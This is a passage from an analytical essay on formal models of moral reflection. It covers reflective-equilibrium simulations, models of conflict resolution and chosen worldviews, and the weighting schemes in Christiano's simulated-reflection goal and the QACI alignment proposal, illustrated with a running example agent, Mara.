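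Beisbart and colleagues give an example in which the tie comes from the sentences themselves. In a pool of seven, s1 implies s3, s4, s5 and the negation of s6, while s2 implies s5, s6, s7 and the negation of s4. An agent who begins by accepting s3 to s7 has as much reason to organize her views around s1 as around s2, and she can't accept both. Her first theory might be s2 together with s3 or, symmetrically, s1 together with s7. In the run they describe, the random choice is s2 and s3. She then gives up s4, drops s3 first as a principle and then as a commitment, and ends with s2 and its consequences. If s1 and s7 are drawn instead, she can end with s1 and its consequences, which score just as well.

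Beisbart and colleagues ran the process on this pool from 500 random sets of initial commitments. In 95% of cases it stopped at a global optimum, and 75% of those optima were full equilibria. When they used four fixed sets of initial commitments and varied the weights at random, the figures were 88% and 65%. They broke ties at random, so an endpoint that more of the random choices led to would tend to appear more often in their results.

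### How often separate agents end in the same place

Critics of reflective equilibrium have long argued that people who start from different judgments will end with different ones, and some add that the method can justify almost anything. To test both claims, Freivogel generated 13,000 random pools, each with seven sentences and five to eight arguments of one or two premises. He gave each pool two random sets of initial commitments, for a total of 26,000 starting points. At every tie, the program followed all the tied options, so each starting point produced a complete set of branches.

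He counted only full equilibria, reasoning that an endpoint with room for improvement can't count against the method. Of the 26,000 starting points, 13,621 led to at least one full equilibrium. Of these, 10,440 led to exactly one, which is 77% of those 13,621 but 40% of all starting points. The restriction works like deleting Mara's deceptive paths and rescaling the rest, so the 77% describes only reflection that goes well by the model's standards.

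Two agents with different initial commitments agreed much less often. In 2,444 pairs, each agent had a single full equilibrium, and it was the same one in 648 of those pairs (27%). *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, by Baumgaertner and Lassiter, uses a different kind of model and also finds that shared equilibria are surprisingly hard to reach.

Freivogel then looked for weaker forms of agreement. Two sets of commitments are *compatible* if an agent could hold both without contradiction. Among pairs in which both agents reached a full equilibrium, the share with compatible commitments rose from 7% before the process to 31% after it. Of the pairs that started out compatible, 83% stayed so, and 27% of the incompatible pairs became compatible. Average similarity, which compares two agents sentence by sentence and counts a contradiction as twice as bad as one agent's silence, rose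 from 0.46 to 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1. Reflection in the model brings agents closer together, but more than two-thirds of pairs still contradict each other afterward.

Even these percentages depend on how outcomes are counted. When an agent had several full equilibria, Freivogel paired each one with each of the other agent's, so 3,940 pairs of agents produced 7,368 pairs of outcomes. Two agents with three and four equilibria count twelve times, while two agents with one each count once. The agents whose reflection can end in the most equilibria therefore have the most influence on the result.

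He chose his weights because they tended to produce full equilibria, and he reran the simulations with four other settings. The table lists the weights in the order account, systematicity, faithfulness.

| Weights | One agent, one endpoint | Two agents, same endpoint | Compatible at start | Compatible at end | Median number of endpoints per pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35, 0.55, 0.10 | 83% | 34% | 18% | 57% | 16 |
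| 0.55, 0.35, 0.10 | 77% | 27% | 7% | 31% | 22 |
| 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 78% | 31% | 5% | 31% | 32 |
| 0.55, 0.20, 0.25 | 79% | 24% | 13% | 30% | 33 |
| 0.46, 0.10, 0.44 | 78% | 15% | 13% | 23% | 55 |

The share of agents with a single endpoint hardly changes, but agreement between agents varies a great deal and is highest where systematicity counts most. Freivogel's explanation is that few theories are both short and rich in consequences, so agents who value those qualities have fewer theories to settle on. That is plausible, but agreement that comes from a shared taste for simple theories is evidence for those theories only if simple moral theories are more likely to be right.

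The last column comes from a second experiment, in which Freivogel ran the process on 30 random pools from every possible set of initial commitments, 2,186 per pool. This is close to a small version of Tomasik's count, with every starting mind included once. With the main weights, a median of 870 starting points per pool reached a full equilibrium, but the median number of different equilibria they reached was only 22, so the method is far from letting every view survive. Still, in all 30 pools, every sentence was part of some full equilibrium, and so was its negation. The endpoints from a single starting point covered both sides of every sentence in only 8 of 30,879 individual simulations.

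In one of these pools, 1,143 starting points led to 22 full equilibria. The median equilibrium drew 23 starting points, but the average must be at least 1,143 / 22, or about 52, so a few equilibria drew far more than the rest. Counting each equilibrium once gives it a weight of 1/22, or 4.5%. Weighting by starting points would give the median equilibrium at most about 2% and the largest ones much more. Freivogel reports the number of distinct endpoints and doesn't weight them by how many starting points or branches lead to each. This suits his purpose, since critics who say that anything goes are making a claim about what is possible.

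### Four versions of the model

Freivogel and Cacean (2024), in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, examined how far such results depend on details of the model that nobody had defended. The original scores have the form 1 − x². They note in the *Introduction* that nothing in the original paper motivates the square, so they also tried 1 − x. The original agent considers every possible theory, or every possible set of commitments, at each step, which they call semi-global optimization. They compared this with a *local* search, in which the agent can change her attitude to only one sentence at a time.

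Combining the two changes gives four versions. Freivogel and Cacean ran each version on pools of six, seven, eight and nine sentences, with 50 random argument structures per pool size, 20 sets of initial commitments and 36 settings of the weights. They recorded 4,136,547 branches across the resulting 576,000 setups.

| Version | Endpoints that are optimal | Branches that end at an optimum | Optima that some branch reaches | Endpoints that are full equilibria | Branches that end at a full equilibrium |
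|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared, semi-global (original) | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.49 | 0.093 | 0.088 |
| Linear, semi-global | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.33 | 0.235 | 0.235 |
| Squared, local | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.052 | 0.081 |
| Linear, local | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.14 | 0.198 | 0.479 |

The original version reached a full equilibrium in about 9% of runs in the larger study, compared with about 71% in its first test. The 71% follows from Beisbart and colleagues' two percentages for random starting points, 95% and 75%. Beisbart and colleagues used one argument structure and one well-chosen setting of the weights, while Freivogel and Cacean averaged over 200 structures and all 36 settings.

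A local search is more realistic, because people seldom rebuild a whole moral theory in one step, but it also gets stuck more easily, and its endpoints are optimal less than half the time. In *Global Optima and Fixed Points*, Freivogel and Cacean also show that about half of the optima are unreachable by any branch in the original version, and 86% are unreachable in the linear local version. Weighting endpoints by the paths that reach them gives all of these optima a weight of zero, although nothing is better by the agent's own standards. Mara, too, might never reach a view that suits her considered judgments as well as any other, because getting there would take her through intermediate positions that each look worse to her than the one before.

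The weights in Z matter as much as the version. Endpoints are more often optimal when systematicity has more weight and account has less. Reducing the weight on faithfulness lets the agent move further from her initial views and spreads the optima further apart. For the linear versions, Freivogel and Cacean prove in *The Tipping Line of Linear Model Variants* that if account has more weight than faithfulness, every global optimum is a full equilibrium, and if faithfulness has more weight, every global optimum keeps the agent as close as possible to her initial commitments.

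On the boundary, where account and faithfulness have equal weight, many sets of commitments can tie for best. Suppose the theory contradicts one of the agent's initial commitments. With linear scores, reversing that commitment raises account by one unit and lowers faithfulness by one unit, so her total score stays the same. With three such commitments, 2³ = 8 sets are equally good. In *General Ensemble Properties*, Freivogel and Cacean report averages of 11, 32 and 25 global optima per setup for three of the settings on this boundary, compared with one to three for most others. Those three settings, out of 36, produced nearly two-fifths of all the optima in the linear versions. They were included only because the study varied the weights in steps of 0.1, which sometimes makes two weights exactly equal. A grid that avoided exact equality would probably have removed most of these optima and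 changed the overall percentages without any change in the agents.

### Counting branches and counting endpoints

The table gives two figures for optimal endpoints and two for full equilibria because Freivogel and Cacean count in two ways. They count each distinct fixed point of a setup once from what they call the result perspective, and once for every branch that ends there from the process perspective. The choice of perspective makes almost no difference for the two semi-global versions, since most of their endpoints are reached by a single branch. In the linear local version, counting by branch raises the share of full equilibria from 20% to 48%.

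The raw numbers in *Full RE States* explain the jump. The linear local version has 228,122 distinct endpoints and 1,303,077 branches. On average, about 14 branches lead to each endpoint that is a full equilibrium, and about 4 lead to each of the others. The linear local version is therefore by far the best of the four at finding full equilibria if we count branches, but the linear semi-global version beats it if we count distinct endpoints.

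The counting method can even change a trend. In the linear local version, full equilibria make up a smaller share of distinct endpoints as the pool grows, but the share of branches that reach one stays roughly constant. Someone extrapolating to larger moral problems would draw a more pessimistic conclusion from the first measure.

Freivogel and Cacean suggest reading the branch count as the probability that a process will end in an optimum. This is right only if all branches are equally probable, and the model's rule for ties doesn't generally make them so. Suppose an agent's first step is a tie between two theories. One leads straight to endpoint P. The other leads to a three-way tie between sets of commitments, two of which lead to Q and one to R.

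| Rule | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each distinct endpoint counts once | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Each branch counts once | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Each tied option is equally likely | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |

An agent who drew lots at each tie would end at P half the time, but counting branches makes Q seem the most likely endpoint. This happens because each late tie adds branches without making the agent any more likely to reach that tie. Mara's seven paths showed the same partition dependence, though here the program sets the partition.

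Pooling the setups adds a second distortion. Freivogel and Cacean add up the branches of all setups before calculating a share, so a setup with 300 branches counts 300 times as much as a setup with one. They also stopped any run that exceeded 400 branches or 100 steps. This removed only 2,765 setups, or about 0.5%, but if all of these had exceeded the branch limit, they would have added over 1.1 million branches, more than a quarter of the number recorded.

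A large number of branches can also result from a quirk of the scoring. Some endpoints are *trivial*, which means the agent ends up with one principle and one commitment. According to the *Summary* of the assessment, trivial endpoints make up a substantial share of the linear local version's branches but not of its distinct endpoints. In *Trivial Endpoints*, Freivogel and Cacean suspect that the cause is a known flaw in the measure of systematicity, which gives the top score to every theory with a single principle. In the trolley example, Switch alone and Never kill both scored 1 for systematicity, although Never kill implies three of the other sentences or their negations and Switch implies only one. A trivial endpoint can be a full equilibrium if its one principle implies nothing further, so some of the 48% may be agents who have given up almost all their beliefs.

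Each of the three rules suits some purpose. Counting distinct endpoints is enough to find out whether a view could survive reflection at all. Forecasting how likely each endpoint is requires the chances at each tie, and for that purpose only the third rule follows from how the model works. The studies don't publish that figure. It would be easy to compute from the branches, but it would still be a forecast about an agent who settles close moral questions at random.

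### From random sentences to people

The two large studies use letters in place of meaningful sentences, connected by randomly generated arguments, and the agents' initial commitments are random too. In the 2024 study, only about 55% of the initial sets were consistent with the arguments. Mara's opinions came from her family, her friends and her own feelings, so her starting point isn't a random draw from everything she could have thought. Freivogel's average over all possible starting points therefore describes the method rather than Mara.

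The model leaves out the order in which someone hears arguments, which decides so much in Mara's case. Every sentence and argument is in the pool from the beginning, and the agent takes all of them into account at every step. Freivogel notes that in the original version, one starting point can lead to different endpoints only through ties. The finding that 77% of successful starting points have a single endpoint is therefore no evidence that order matters little in real reflection. If sentences were added one at a time, far fewer starting points might have a single endpoint, or agents might correct for the order once they had seen everything, as the commenter who appealed to Bayes' rule expects.

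Exact ties are an odd way to represent human indecision. They arise because the model counts sentences, so giving up one commitment counts as much as giving up any other. Beisbart and colleagues mention that one could let the agent hold some commitments more firmly than others. Real people do, and ties would then become rare. Freivogel expects realistic problems to produce more ties and more endpoints because they involve many more sentences, but this may not hold once commitments differ in strength. People do face near-ties, in which tiredness or a friend's remark tips the balance, but in the model the option that scores slightly higher always wins.

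The number of sentences is a further obstacle. A published reconstruction of one article on trolley cases has 25, which means about 850 billion sets of commitments to compare at each step. An application to the precautionary principle has more than a hundred. Freivogel and Cacean say that their results provide no solid basis for extrapolating to larger pools. The local versions could handle pools this large, but their endpoints were optimal less often as the pools grew.

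Finally, someone has to choose the weights in Z. Beisbart and colleagues consider whether the method requires particular weights, the weights depend on the topic, or each person is free to set them. If Mara is free to set them and doesn't know how much she values a tidy theory over her first convictions, her endpoint weights depend on how likely each setting is. Averaging over the 36 settings in the study treats them all as equally likely, which applies the principle of indifference again. In the trolley example, moving 0.15 of the weight from one standard to another changed her view of the switch.

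## Models in which the rule for a step decides the endpoint

In the simulations of the last section, an agent sees every sentence and argument at once, but people usually meet moral cases one at a time. When a case conflicts with a principle they hold, they can respond in several ways, and the method of reflective equilibrium doesn't specify which to choose. Baumgaertner and Lassiter built their model around this choice.

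A case is represented as a string of yes-or-no answers to questions about its features. A principle has a *center case*, its paradigm, and a *tolerance*, the largest share of features in which a case may differ from the center and still fall under the principle. With four features and a tolerance of 0.25, a principle covers its center case and the four cases that differ from it in one feature.

Suppose Mara's principle is about which ways of treating animals are wrong. She asks four questions about each: is it painful, does it kill the animal, could people easily do without it, and is the animal a pet? Her center case is YYYN, a painful and avoidable killing of an animal that isn't a pet, as on a factory farm. Her tolerance is 0.25.

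Some cases come with an intuition that they belong under the principle, some with an intuition that they don't, and others with no intuition. Mara takes the cases in turn. If she has no intuition, or if her intuition agrees with her principle, she follows the principle. If the two conflict, she does one of four things:

- She changes the center case, altering as few features as will make the principle agree with her intuition.
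- She changes the tolerance by just enough to do the same.
- She suppresses the intuition and follows the principle.
- She postpones the case. When it comes up again it has lost its intuition, so the principle decides.

Her verdicts are final, so she can't change her principle in a way that would reverse one. If no permitted change would help, she postpones the case. No case comes up more than twice, so she is guaranteed to reach an equilibrium, where her principle matches her verdict on every possible case.

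### One conflict and four endpoints

Mara first considers NYYY, the painless and avoidable killing of a pet. She feels that it is wrong, but her principle doesn't cover it because the case differs from her center case in two of four features. If she has no intuitions about any other case, her response to this conflict determines her endpoint.

She can bring the case under her principle by changing one feature of the center, which makes it either NYYN (the painless killing of an animal that isn't a pet) or YYYY (the painful killing of a pet). She can also raise her tolerance to 0.5. If she suppresses the intuition or postpones the case, she keeps her original principle.

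Baumgaertner and Lassiter give most agents a main strategy and a small chance of using each of the others. For example, an agent whose main strategy is to change the center does so 94% of the time and uses each of the other three strategies 2% of the time. The remaining agents pick a strategy at random. The table below shows Mara's endpoint weights if she is equally likely to choose either new center. The last column gives the expected number of different endpoints among ten agents exactly like her.

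| Mara's disposition | Center NYYN | Center YYYY | Tolerance 0.5 | Principle unchanged | Different endpoints among ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes the center 94% of the time | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 2.5 |
| Changes the tolerance 94% of the time | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.94 | 0.04 | 1.5 |
| Picks a strategy at random | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 3.4 |

The endpoints have different implications for what she should do. Painlessly killing a farm animal isn't wrong if her center is YYYY, but it is wrong at the other three endpoints. The principles centered on NYYN and YYYY each cover five of the sixteen possible cases, but only two cases fall under both.

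The example also shows a weakness in the model. If Mara's center is NYYN, she judges that killing a pet painlessly is wrong but killing it painfully is not, because the painful killing differs from her center in two features. A principle in this model measures resemblance to a paradigm, so it can't express the idea that pain makes an act worse.

### Ten agents with the same starting point

In the simulations, cases have five features, which makes 32 possible cases. Leaving out principles that cover everything or nothing, there are

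(5 − 1) × 2⁵ = 128

possible principles, so two agents who picked one at random would agree once in 128 times. Baumgaertner and Lassiter ran groups of ten agents who never communicated, and counted how many different equilibria each group reached. They varied the strength of the main disposition from 90% to 100%, the starting tolerance from 0.2 to 0.8, and the share of cases with intuitions from 2% to 100%. They also varied whether the agents shared a starting principle, an order of cases, and a ranking of which features to change first.

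Groups whose members started with different principles reached close to ten equilibria on average. Sharing a starting principle helped agreement more than anything else, but the number of equilibria still rose with the number of intuitions, because each intuition is a possible conflict. Agents who mainly changed their tolerance agreed most often, partly because an agent who changes nothing else can end at only four tolerances. Some of these agents lowered their tolerance so far that they accepted no case, not even their center case. Until half of the cases carried intuitions, agents who mainly changed the center did no better than agents who picked strategies at random.

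The groups came close to full agreement only when their members shared a starting principle, dispositions, a ranking of features, the number of intuitions and the order of the cases. Even then, some groups split. Baumgaertner and Lassiter also tried giving the intuitions a pattern, so that an agent could feel drawn to accept a case only if the case had a certain feature. This helped groups agree only when at most 10% of cases carried intuitions. With 32 cases, 10% is about three cases and 2% is less than one, so the agents who agreed in these runs had very little to disagree about.

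Baumgaertner and Lassiter conclude that people with the same starting point can each reach a unique but different equilibrium. "Unique" here means that each agent's reflection ends with exactly one principle, though the same agent might reach a different one if the process were rerun. Ten agents who share everything are in effect ten runs of one person's reflection, so the variation among them is also variation in where that person might end up.

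The philosophers Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath argued that people who follow the method perfectly may disagree because they start from different places. In this model, people who start from the same place can also disagree, because each conflict is a *choice point* that the method leaves open. Since verdicts are final, a choice at one conflict restricts what the agent can do at every later one. If all ten agents had the same intuitions, met the cases in the same order and resolved every conflict in the same way, they would all end with the same principle. Baumgaertner and Lassiter note that agreement could therefore result from similar histories of choices and be little evidence about the subject the agents were thinking about.

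They defend final verdicts as a simplification that makes equilibrium easier to reach. This is true for a single agent, who might otherwise reopen cases forever. It is less clear that final verdicts help agents agree with each other, because reopening a case could undo the effect of an early accident. The agents in Freivogel's simulations can drop earlier judgments, and reflection made them more alike on average. But they started with different judgments, whereas ten agents who share a starting principle already agree, so reflection can reduce their agreement but not increase it.

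Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that agents who told each other their verdicts would also agree more often, much as judges do when they follow precedent, but they left this for later work.

### Choosing a future worldview

Mara has no say in the rule that governs her steps in that model. She would have more control in the economic theory that Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues (2021) present in *A Theory of Chosen Preferences*, where people choose worldviews that shape how they later judge their experiences. A person may choose a worldview partly because she would be more satisfied living by it. Many people wouldn't call that moral reflection, but it is a rule for changing one's values, and it has endpoints.

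The main parameter is *mindset flexibility*, a trait that determines how much weight a person gives to her present worldview and how much to the one she expects to hold later. Liu (2026), in *Persistent Mixed Worldviews in the Theory of Chosen Preferences*, writes λ for the weight on the present worldview, so a higher λ means less flexibility. A person values an action in some future period at

(1 − λ) × (its value under the worldview she will hold then) + λ × (its value under her present worldview)

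Suppose Mara can hold either of two *pure* worldviews, X (preventing suffering) and Y (humanity's survival), or a mixture. A mixture values each action at the weighted average of the values that X and Y give it. She can devote her life to animals, devote it to humanity's future, or compromise and live much as she does now. Liu's main example uses these values:

| Worldview | Compromise | Devotion to animals | Devotion to the future |
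|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| Y | 0 | −3 | 1 |

Mara begins evenly divided. Either form of devotion is then worth (0.5 × 1) + (0.5 × −3) = −1 to her, so for now she compromises. But she could adopt X and devote herself to animals from tomorrow. That would be worth 1 to her later self and −1 to her present self, so she values each day of it at

(1 − λ) × 1 + λ × (−1) = 1 − 2λ

A day of compromise is worth 0 under every worldview. Conversion is therefore better than compromise if λ is below 1/2 and worse if λ is above 1/2.

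This comparison doesn't settle what Mara will do, because she can't bind her later selves and has to predict how they will act. Liu therefore looks for a *stationary Markov-perfect equilibrium*, a policy that gives an action and a next worldview for every worldview she might currently hold. The policy is an equilibrium if no version of her could do better by departing from it once, given that all later versions will follow it. "Equilibrium" has a different meaning here than in "reflective equilibrium", since the policy covers the whole course of her life, including her changes of worldview.

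For Mara's evenly divided starting point, Liu proves three results, which hold however much she discounts the future:

- If λ is below 1/2, she adopts a pure worldview after one period and keeps it, in every equilibrium.
- If λ is exactly 1/2, there are equilibria in which she converts and others in which she compromises forever.
- If λ is above 1/2, she compromises forever in every equilibrium, and the weight on X always stays between 1/4 and 3/4.

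The proof of the third result starts from the fact that, above the threshold, no future period can be worth more than 0 to Mara as she is now. The total value C of her plan is therefore at most 0. She could instead keep her present worldview for one more period and then carry on as planned, which is worth 0 + δC, where δ is her discount factor, between 0 and 1. In an equilibrium this alternative can't be better than the plan itself, so C ≥ δC, and C is at least 0. C must then be exactly 0, which is possible only if she compromises in every period.

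These results identify possible endpoints but don't weight them. Below the threshold, the example is symmetrical, so nothing in it favors X over Y. Above it, Mara's actions are settled, but her worldview may keep shifting within its range. Her endpoint also depends on where she starts. If she ever held a pure worldview, she would keep it, whatever her flexibility. In an equilibrium Liu constructs for λ = 2/3, she settles at an even mixture if the weight on X starts between 3/8 and 5/8, and otherwise converts.

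### When a compromise can last

The threshold depends on what else is in the model. Liu extends the example to n pure worldviews, each with its own favorite action that is worth 1 under that worldview and −M under all the others. From an even mixture, the threshold is

λ = n / ((n − 1) × (1 + M))

provided that M is greater than 1/(n − 1). Two worldviews and an M of 3 give 1/2, as before. Ten worldviews with the same M bring it down to about 0.28, so a person torn between many views can keep compromising even if she is fairly flexible.

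The available actions matter even more. Without the compromise, Mara would convert at any λ between 0 and 1, because 1 − 2λ is greater than the −1 she would get by staying evenly divided. Bernheim and colleagues prove in their online appendix that, with two worldviews and two actions, a person moves to a pure worldview either at once or in steps. They conjectured that low flexibility would lead to pure worldviews more generally, but Liu's example with a third action is a counterexample.

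In this counterexample, Mara's compromise lasts forever only because X and Y both value it at exactly 0. Liu also proves that if every action a person might choose has a single pure worldview that values it most, then any equilibrium leads to a pure worldview, for any λ between 0 and 1. So if X valued the compromise at 0.0001 instead, Mara would eventually convert in any equilibrium, although Liu doesn't prove that the altered example has one.

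Mara may take a long time to reach her endpoint. Suppose no value in the table changes by more than 0.0001, λ is 0.75, and the discount factor is 0.95. Liu's bound then implies that Mara compromises for at least 95 periods in any equilibrium without randomization. A tiny change in one number moves her endpoint from a permanent mixture to a pure worldview, but she may live the same way for most of her life. Anyone who looks only at endpoints would treat these two versions of Mara as very different.

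The theory also makes the strong assumptions that Mara foresees her later choices correctly, that she can change her worldview without penalty, and that her present actions don't limit her later options. The values that different worldviews give to an action must also lie on a common scale. Suppose we add 0.01 to every value in the row for X. Every version of Mara, pure or mixed, would still rank the three actions as before. But X would now give the compromise a higher value than Y does, so no equilibrium could include a permanent mixture. Her endpoint therefore depends on a number that we can't infer from her choices among these actions.

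### Measuring the rule in people

In Baumgaertner and Lassiter's model, the endpoint depends on how an agent is assumed to respond to a conflict. Researchers could study this directly by asking people to state a principle, presenting a case that conflicts with it, and recording whether they revise the principle, stretch or narrow it, dismiss their intuition, or put the question off. With enough trials, they could replace the assumed 94% with an observed frequency. That frequency might not carry over to other topics, since someone who readily revises a principle about promises may never revise one about killing.

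Mindset flexibility is harder to measure. With two worldviews, the threshold is 2/(1 + M), so a researcher could vary M and see when a person is willing to convert. Someone who would convert when M is 2 but not when it is 4 must have a λ between 0.4 and about 0.67. But the researcher would have to know M, which requires the common scale. Surveys of how satisfied people are before and after a change of outlook might help, if people use the answer scale the same way both times.

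People's behavior over time is also hard to interpret because, as *Stochastic Choice with Distribution-Dependent Preferences* (2026) points out, past choices can both reveal a person's preferences and change them. If Mara becomes more devoted to animals after a year of volunteering, the work may have changed her, or she may have volunteered because she was already inclined that way. The paper also proves that some patterns of behavior can arise when past choices shape preferences but not when preferences change independently of those choices. Some data could therefore show that choices had shaped preferences, but that alone would not give a value for λ.

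### Probabilities over rules

Someone unsure which rule Mara follows could assign a probability to each rule and average the endpoint weights, much as Tomasik's count averages over methods of extrapolation. Suppose Mara is equally likely to follow the rule that mainly changes the center or the one that mainly changes the tolerance. Averaging the first two rows of her table gives 0.24 to each of the new centers, 0.48 to the wider tolerance and 0.04 to the unchanged principle. If the probabilities come from observing how people like Mara handle conflicts, the result is an ordinary forecast, and it is better than assuming without evidence that she follows one particular rule.

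Some conclusions hold however likely each of Mara's three possible dispositions is. Killing a farm animal painlessly is wrong at every endpoint except the one centered on YYYY. The endpoints where it is wrong have a total weight of 0.53, 0.99 or 0.875, depending on which disposition Mara has, so their weight is at least 0.53 under any mixture of the three.

Where a conclusion does depend on the probabilities and there are no data, averaging over the possible values of a parameter still requires a choice of measure, now over those values. Suppose we know only that Mara's λ is between 0.25 and 1. If every value in that range is equally likely, λ has a 2/3 probability of being above 1/2, so permanent compromise gets a weight of 2/3. We could instead describe her flexibility by the largest M at which she would still convert, which is 2/λ − 1 and runs from 1 to 7. If every value in that range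 is equally likely, permanent compromise gets a weight of only 1/3, because she compromises forever only if the value is below 3. As with the unknown order of Mara's two arguments, the answer depends on which possibilities we treat as equally likely.

In an appendix, Bernheim and colleagues also consider a version in which a person chooses her future flexibility along with her future worldview. The model then generates her later values of λ, but she still needs a starting value to make the first choice.

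Data on how people resolve conflicts can help predict what Mara will do. These data, like an endpoint's weight, bear on what she *ought* to do only if people tend to resolve such conflicts well.

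## Formal goals that average over hypothetical reflection

Averaging over the rules that Mara might follow requires a source for their probabilities. Two proposals for the goal of a very powerful AI get such weights from a formula. Each defines the goal as the result of a person's hypothetical reflection. The definition has to pick that person out of everything a computer could simulate, so it also needs weights for the possible matches. Nick Bostrom calls the general approach *indirect normativity*, in which designers specify a procedure for finding values instead of listing the values.

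### A simulated person who writes the goal

The earlier proposal comes from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), a critical blog post, summarizes it as first making a mathematical model of one person's brain, then specifying an environment where the modeled person has access to enormous computing power and spends centuries reflecting on what is good. The AI's goal is to maximize whatever utility function the modeled person comes up with. A utility function is a rule that assigns a number to every outcome. Christiano hoped to leave the philosophy to someone who could work on it without a catastrophe looming.

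Nobody can write out a brain by hand, but one could record a great deal about Mara and look for programs that reproduce the recordings. Many programs will do so, and they may give different predictions of what she would think after three centuries. The usual way to choose among them is a *simplicity prior*, which gives shorter programs more weight. It relies on *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. Christiano (2011), in *Hazards for formal specifications*, observed that attempts to specify humans mathematically often depend on such a measure, explicitly or implicitly.

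A goal that averages over these programs could take this form:

U(o) = Σ w(m) × Uₘ(o), summed over all programs m that reproduce the recordings

Here o is an outcome, Uₘ is the utility function that the person simulated by m ends up with, and w(m) is the program's weight. In the standard version, w(m) is proportional to 2^(−length of m in bits), so each extra bit halves the weight. Suppose that only two programs reproduce Mara's recordings, one 1,000 bits long and the other 1,002. She ends at X in the first and at Y in the second, so X gets a weight of 0.8 and Y gets 0.2. Both programs are deterministic, and the 0.8 comes entirely from the two-bit difference in length.

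A commenter on *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart* likes Christiano's design because it assumes little about what morality is. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* objects that the design still makes such assumptions through its technical choices. For example, hunger makes people less charitable and less clear-headed, which is a reason to leave it out of the model, but the capacity to go hungry may also be part of what makes people sympathize with others. Someone must also decide whose brain to use and how long to run the simulation.

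These choices would be harmless if nearly all reflection led to the same values. The post discusses this possibility, comparing the right utility function to a beacon on a high hill that draws travelers away from the lower ones, but argues that it is too uncertain to stake the future on. A commenter on *all we need is a pointer* is 60% confident that just about everyone, including Mao Zedong and the fraudster Sam Bankman-Fried, would converge on nearly the same values if they were rational enough. By that estimate, there is a 40% chance that it matters whose brain the designers use.

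### Replacing a question in a recorded world

In the 2023 post *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal*, Tamsin Leake and Julia Persson of the research organization Orthogonal define a goal by what someone would have written if a file on a computer had contained a different question. They do this without building a model of a brain. QACI stands for "question-answer counterfactual interval".

Suppose that a computer in our world stores a question, a string of bits, and that Mara later reads it and writes an answer. The procedure has four steps:

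1. Consider every candidate universe that a computer could simulate, and search each for the stored question.
2. Replace it with another question of the same length, such as "return a good scoring of actions" padded with zeros.
3. Run the altered universe forward until Mara has written an answer.
4. Evaluate the answer as a piece of mathematics. It should define a *scoring function*, which gives each action open to the AI a score from 0 to 1.

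Replacing the question requires two programs. One separates the question from the rest of a universe's state, and the other combines the rest with a new question. The altered state should share as much of its past as possible with the original, so that Mara remains the same person until she opens the file.

Two large bodies of data, called *observations*, help identify our universe among the candidates. They might include the AI's code, a copy of a language model, Wikipedia and other large parts of the internet. People would produce the first observation before the question and the second after it.

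Mara can spread her reflection over several intervals, because her answer can be a formula that runs the procedure again with new questions. She could write down an unfinished argument and leave it for another version of herself to continue.

Leake and Persson have her rate actions because they see no clear gain in having her rate whole worlds. Christiano considers a similar substitution in *Indirect decision theory* and isn't sure it is a satisfactory alternative.

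### The formula and a worked example

In simplified notation, the weight W of a scoring function u is

W(u) = Σ P(α) × K(ξ) × L(γ₁) × L(γ₂) × L(γ₃) × N(u)

The sum runs over all combinations of α, ξ, γ₁, γ₂ and γ₃ in which the second observation comes after the question. The symbols have these meanings:

- α is a candidate universe, including the rules by which it develops, and P(α) is its weight. In the version that Leake and Persson sketch, α is a starting tape for a universal quantum computer. If the tape, read as a binary number, is t, its weight is proportional to 1/(t + 1)², so an extra binary digit divides the weight by about four.
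- ξ is information that helps with all the searches, such as how to read a certain laptop's memory from the physical state of the universe. K(ξ) is its simplicity weight.
- γ₁, γ₂ and γ₃ are possible locations of the first observation, the second observation and the question. L is the weight of a location. It is larger if the programs that extract and replace the data are short and fast, if the data turn up early, and if the altered states share their past with the original.
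- N(u) is the share of Mara's answers that define u, given a universe, a ξ and a location for the question. These shares add up to one.

The simplicity weight K of a string x is proportional to

Σ 1 / (2^|i| × (n + 1))²

summed over all programs i, and all numbers of steps n, for which i has x on its tape after n steps. Here |i| is the program's length in bits. Because of the square, an extra bit divides a program's contribution by four, not by two.

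An action a then gets the score Σ W(u) × u(a). Instead of averaging, the designers could use bargaining, which Leake and Persson mention as a defense against threats.

Suppose only two universes contain all the data, and the same ξ works for both. The tape for universe 2 is one digit longer, but its data are easier to find.

| | Universe 1 | Universe 2 |
|---|---|---|
| P(α) | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Product of the three L's | 0.01 | 0.02 |
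| P(α) times that product | 0.008 | 0.004 |
| Share of the total | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| N for Mara's scoring function at X | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| N for Mara's scoring function at Y | 0.1 | 0.7 |

After rescaling, X has a weight of (2/3 × 0.9) + (1/3 × 0.3) = 0.7, and Y has a weight of 0.3. Suppose the AI can either end factory farming, which scores 1 at X and 0.2 at Y, or prevent pandemics, which scores 0.3 at X and 1 at Y. Ending factory farming has a weighted score of (0.7 × 1) + (0.3 × 0.2) = 0.76, and preventing pandemics has (0.7 × 0.3) + (0.3 × 1) = 0.51, so the AI ends factory farming.

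Suppose Mara answers in almost every future of universe 1 but in only 1% of the futures of universe 2. Because the shares N are made to add up to one, that 1% still receives universe 2's full third of the weight. Leake and Persson do this on purpose, because they don't want to penalize a question's location for having an answer that is harder to find. The effect is the same as when we deleted Mara's deceptive paths and rescaled the rest.

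### Simplicity is not the chance of reflecting that way

The two proposals put their weights on different things.

| | Christiano's design, averaged over programs | QACI |
|---|---|---|
| Models of the person | Weighted by simplicity | None, since the person is part of a universe |
| Universes | None, since the designers specify the environment | Weighted by simplicity |
| Locations of the data | None, since the recordings are given | Weighted by simplicity, speed and time |
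| Courses of reflection | Fixed by each program | Weighted by each universe's physics and by time |

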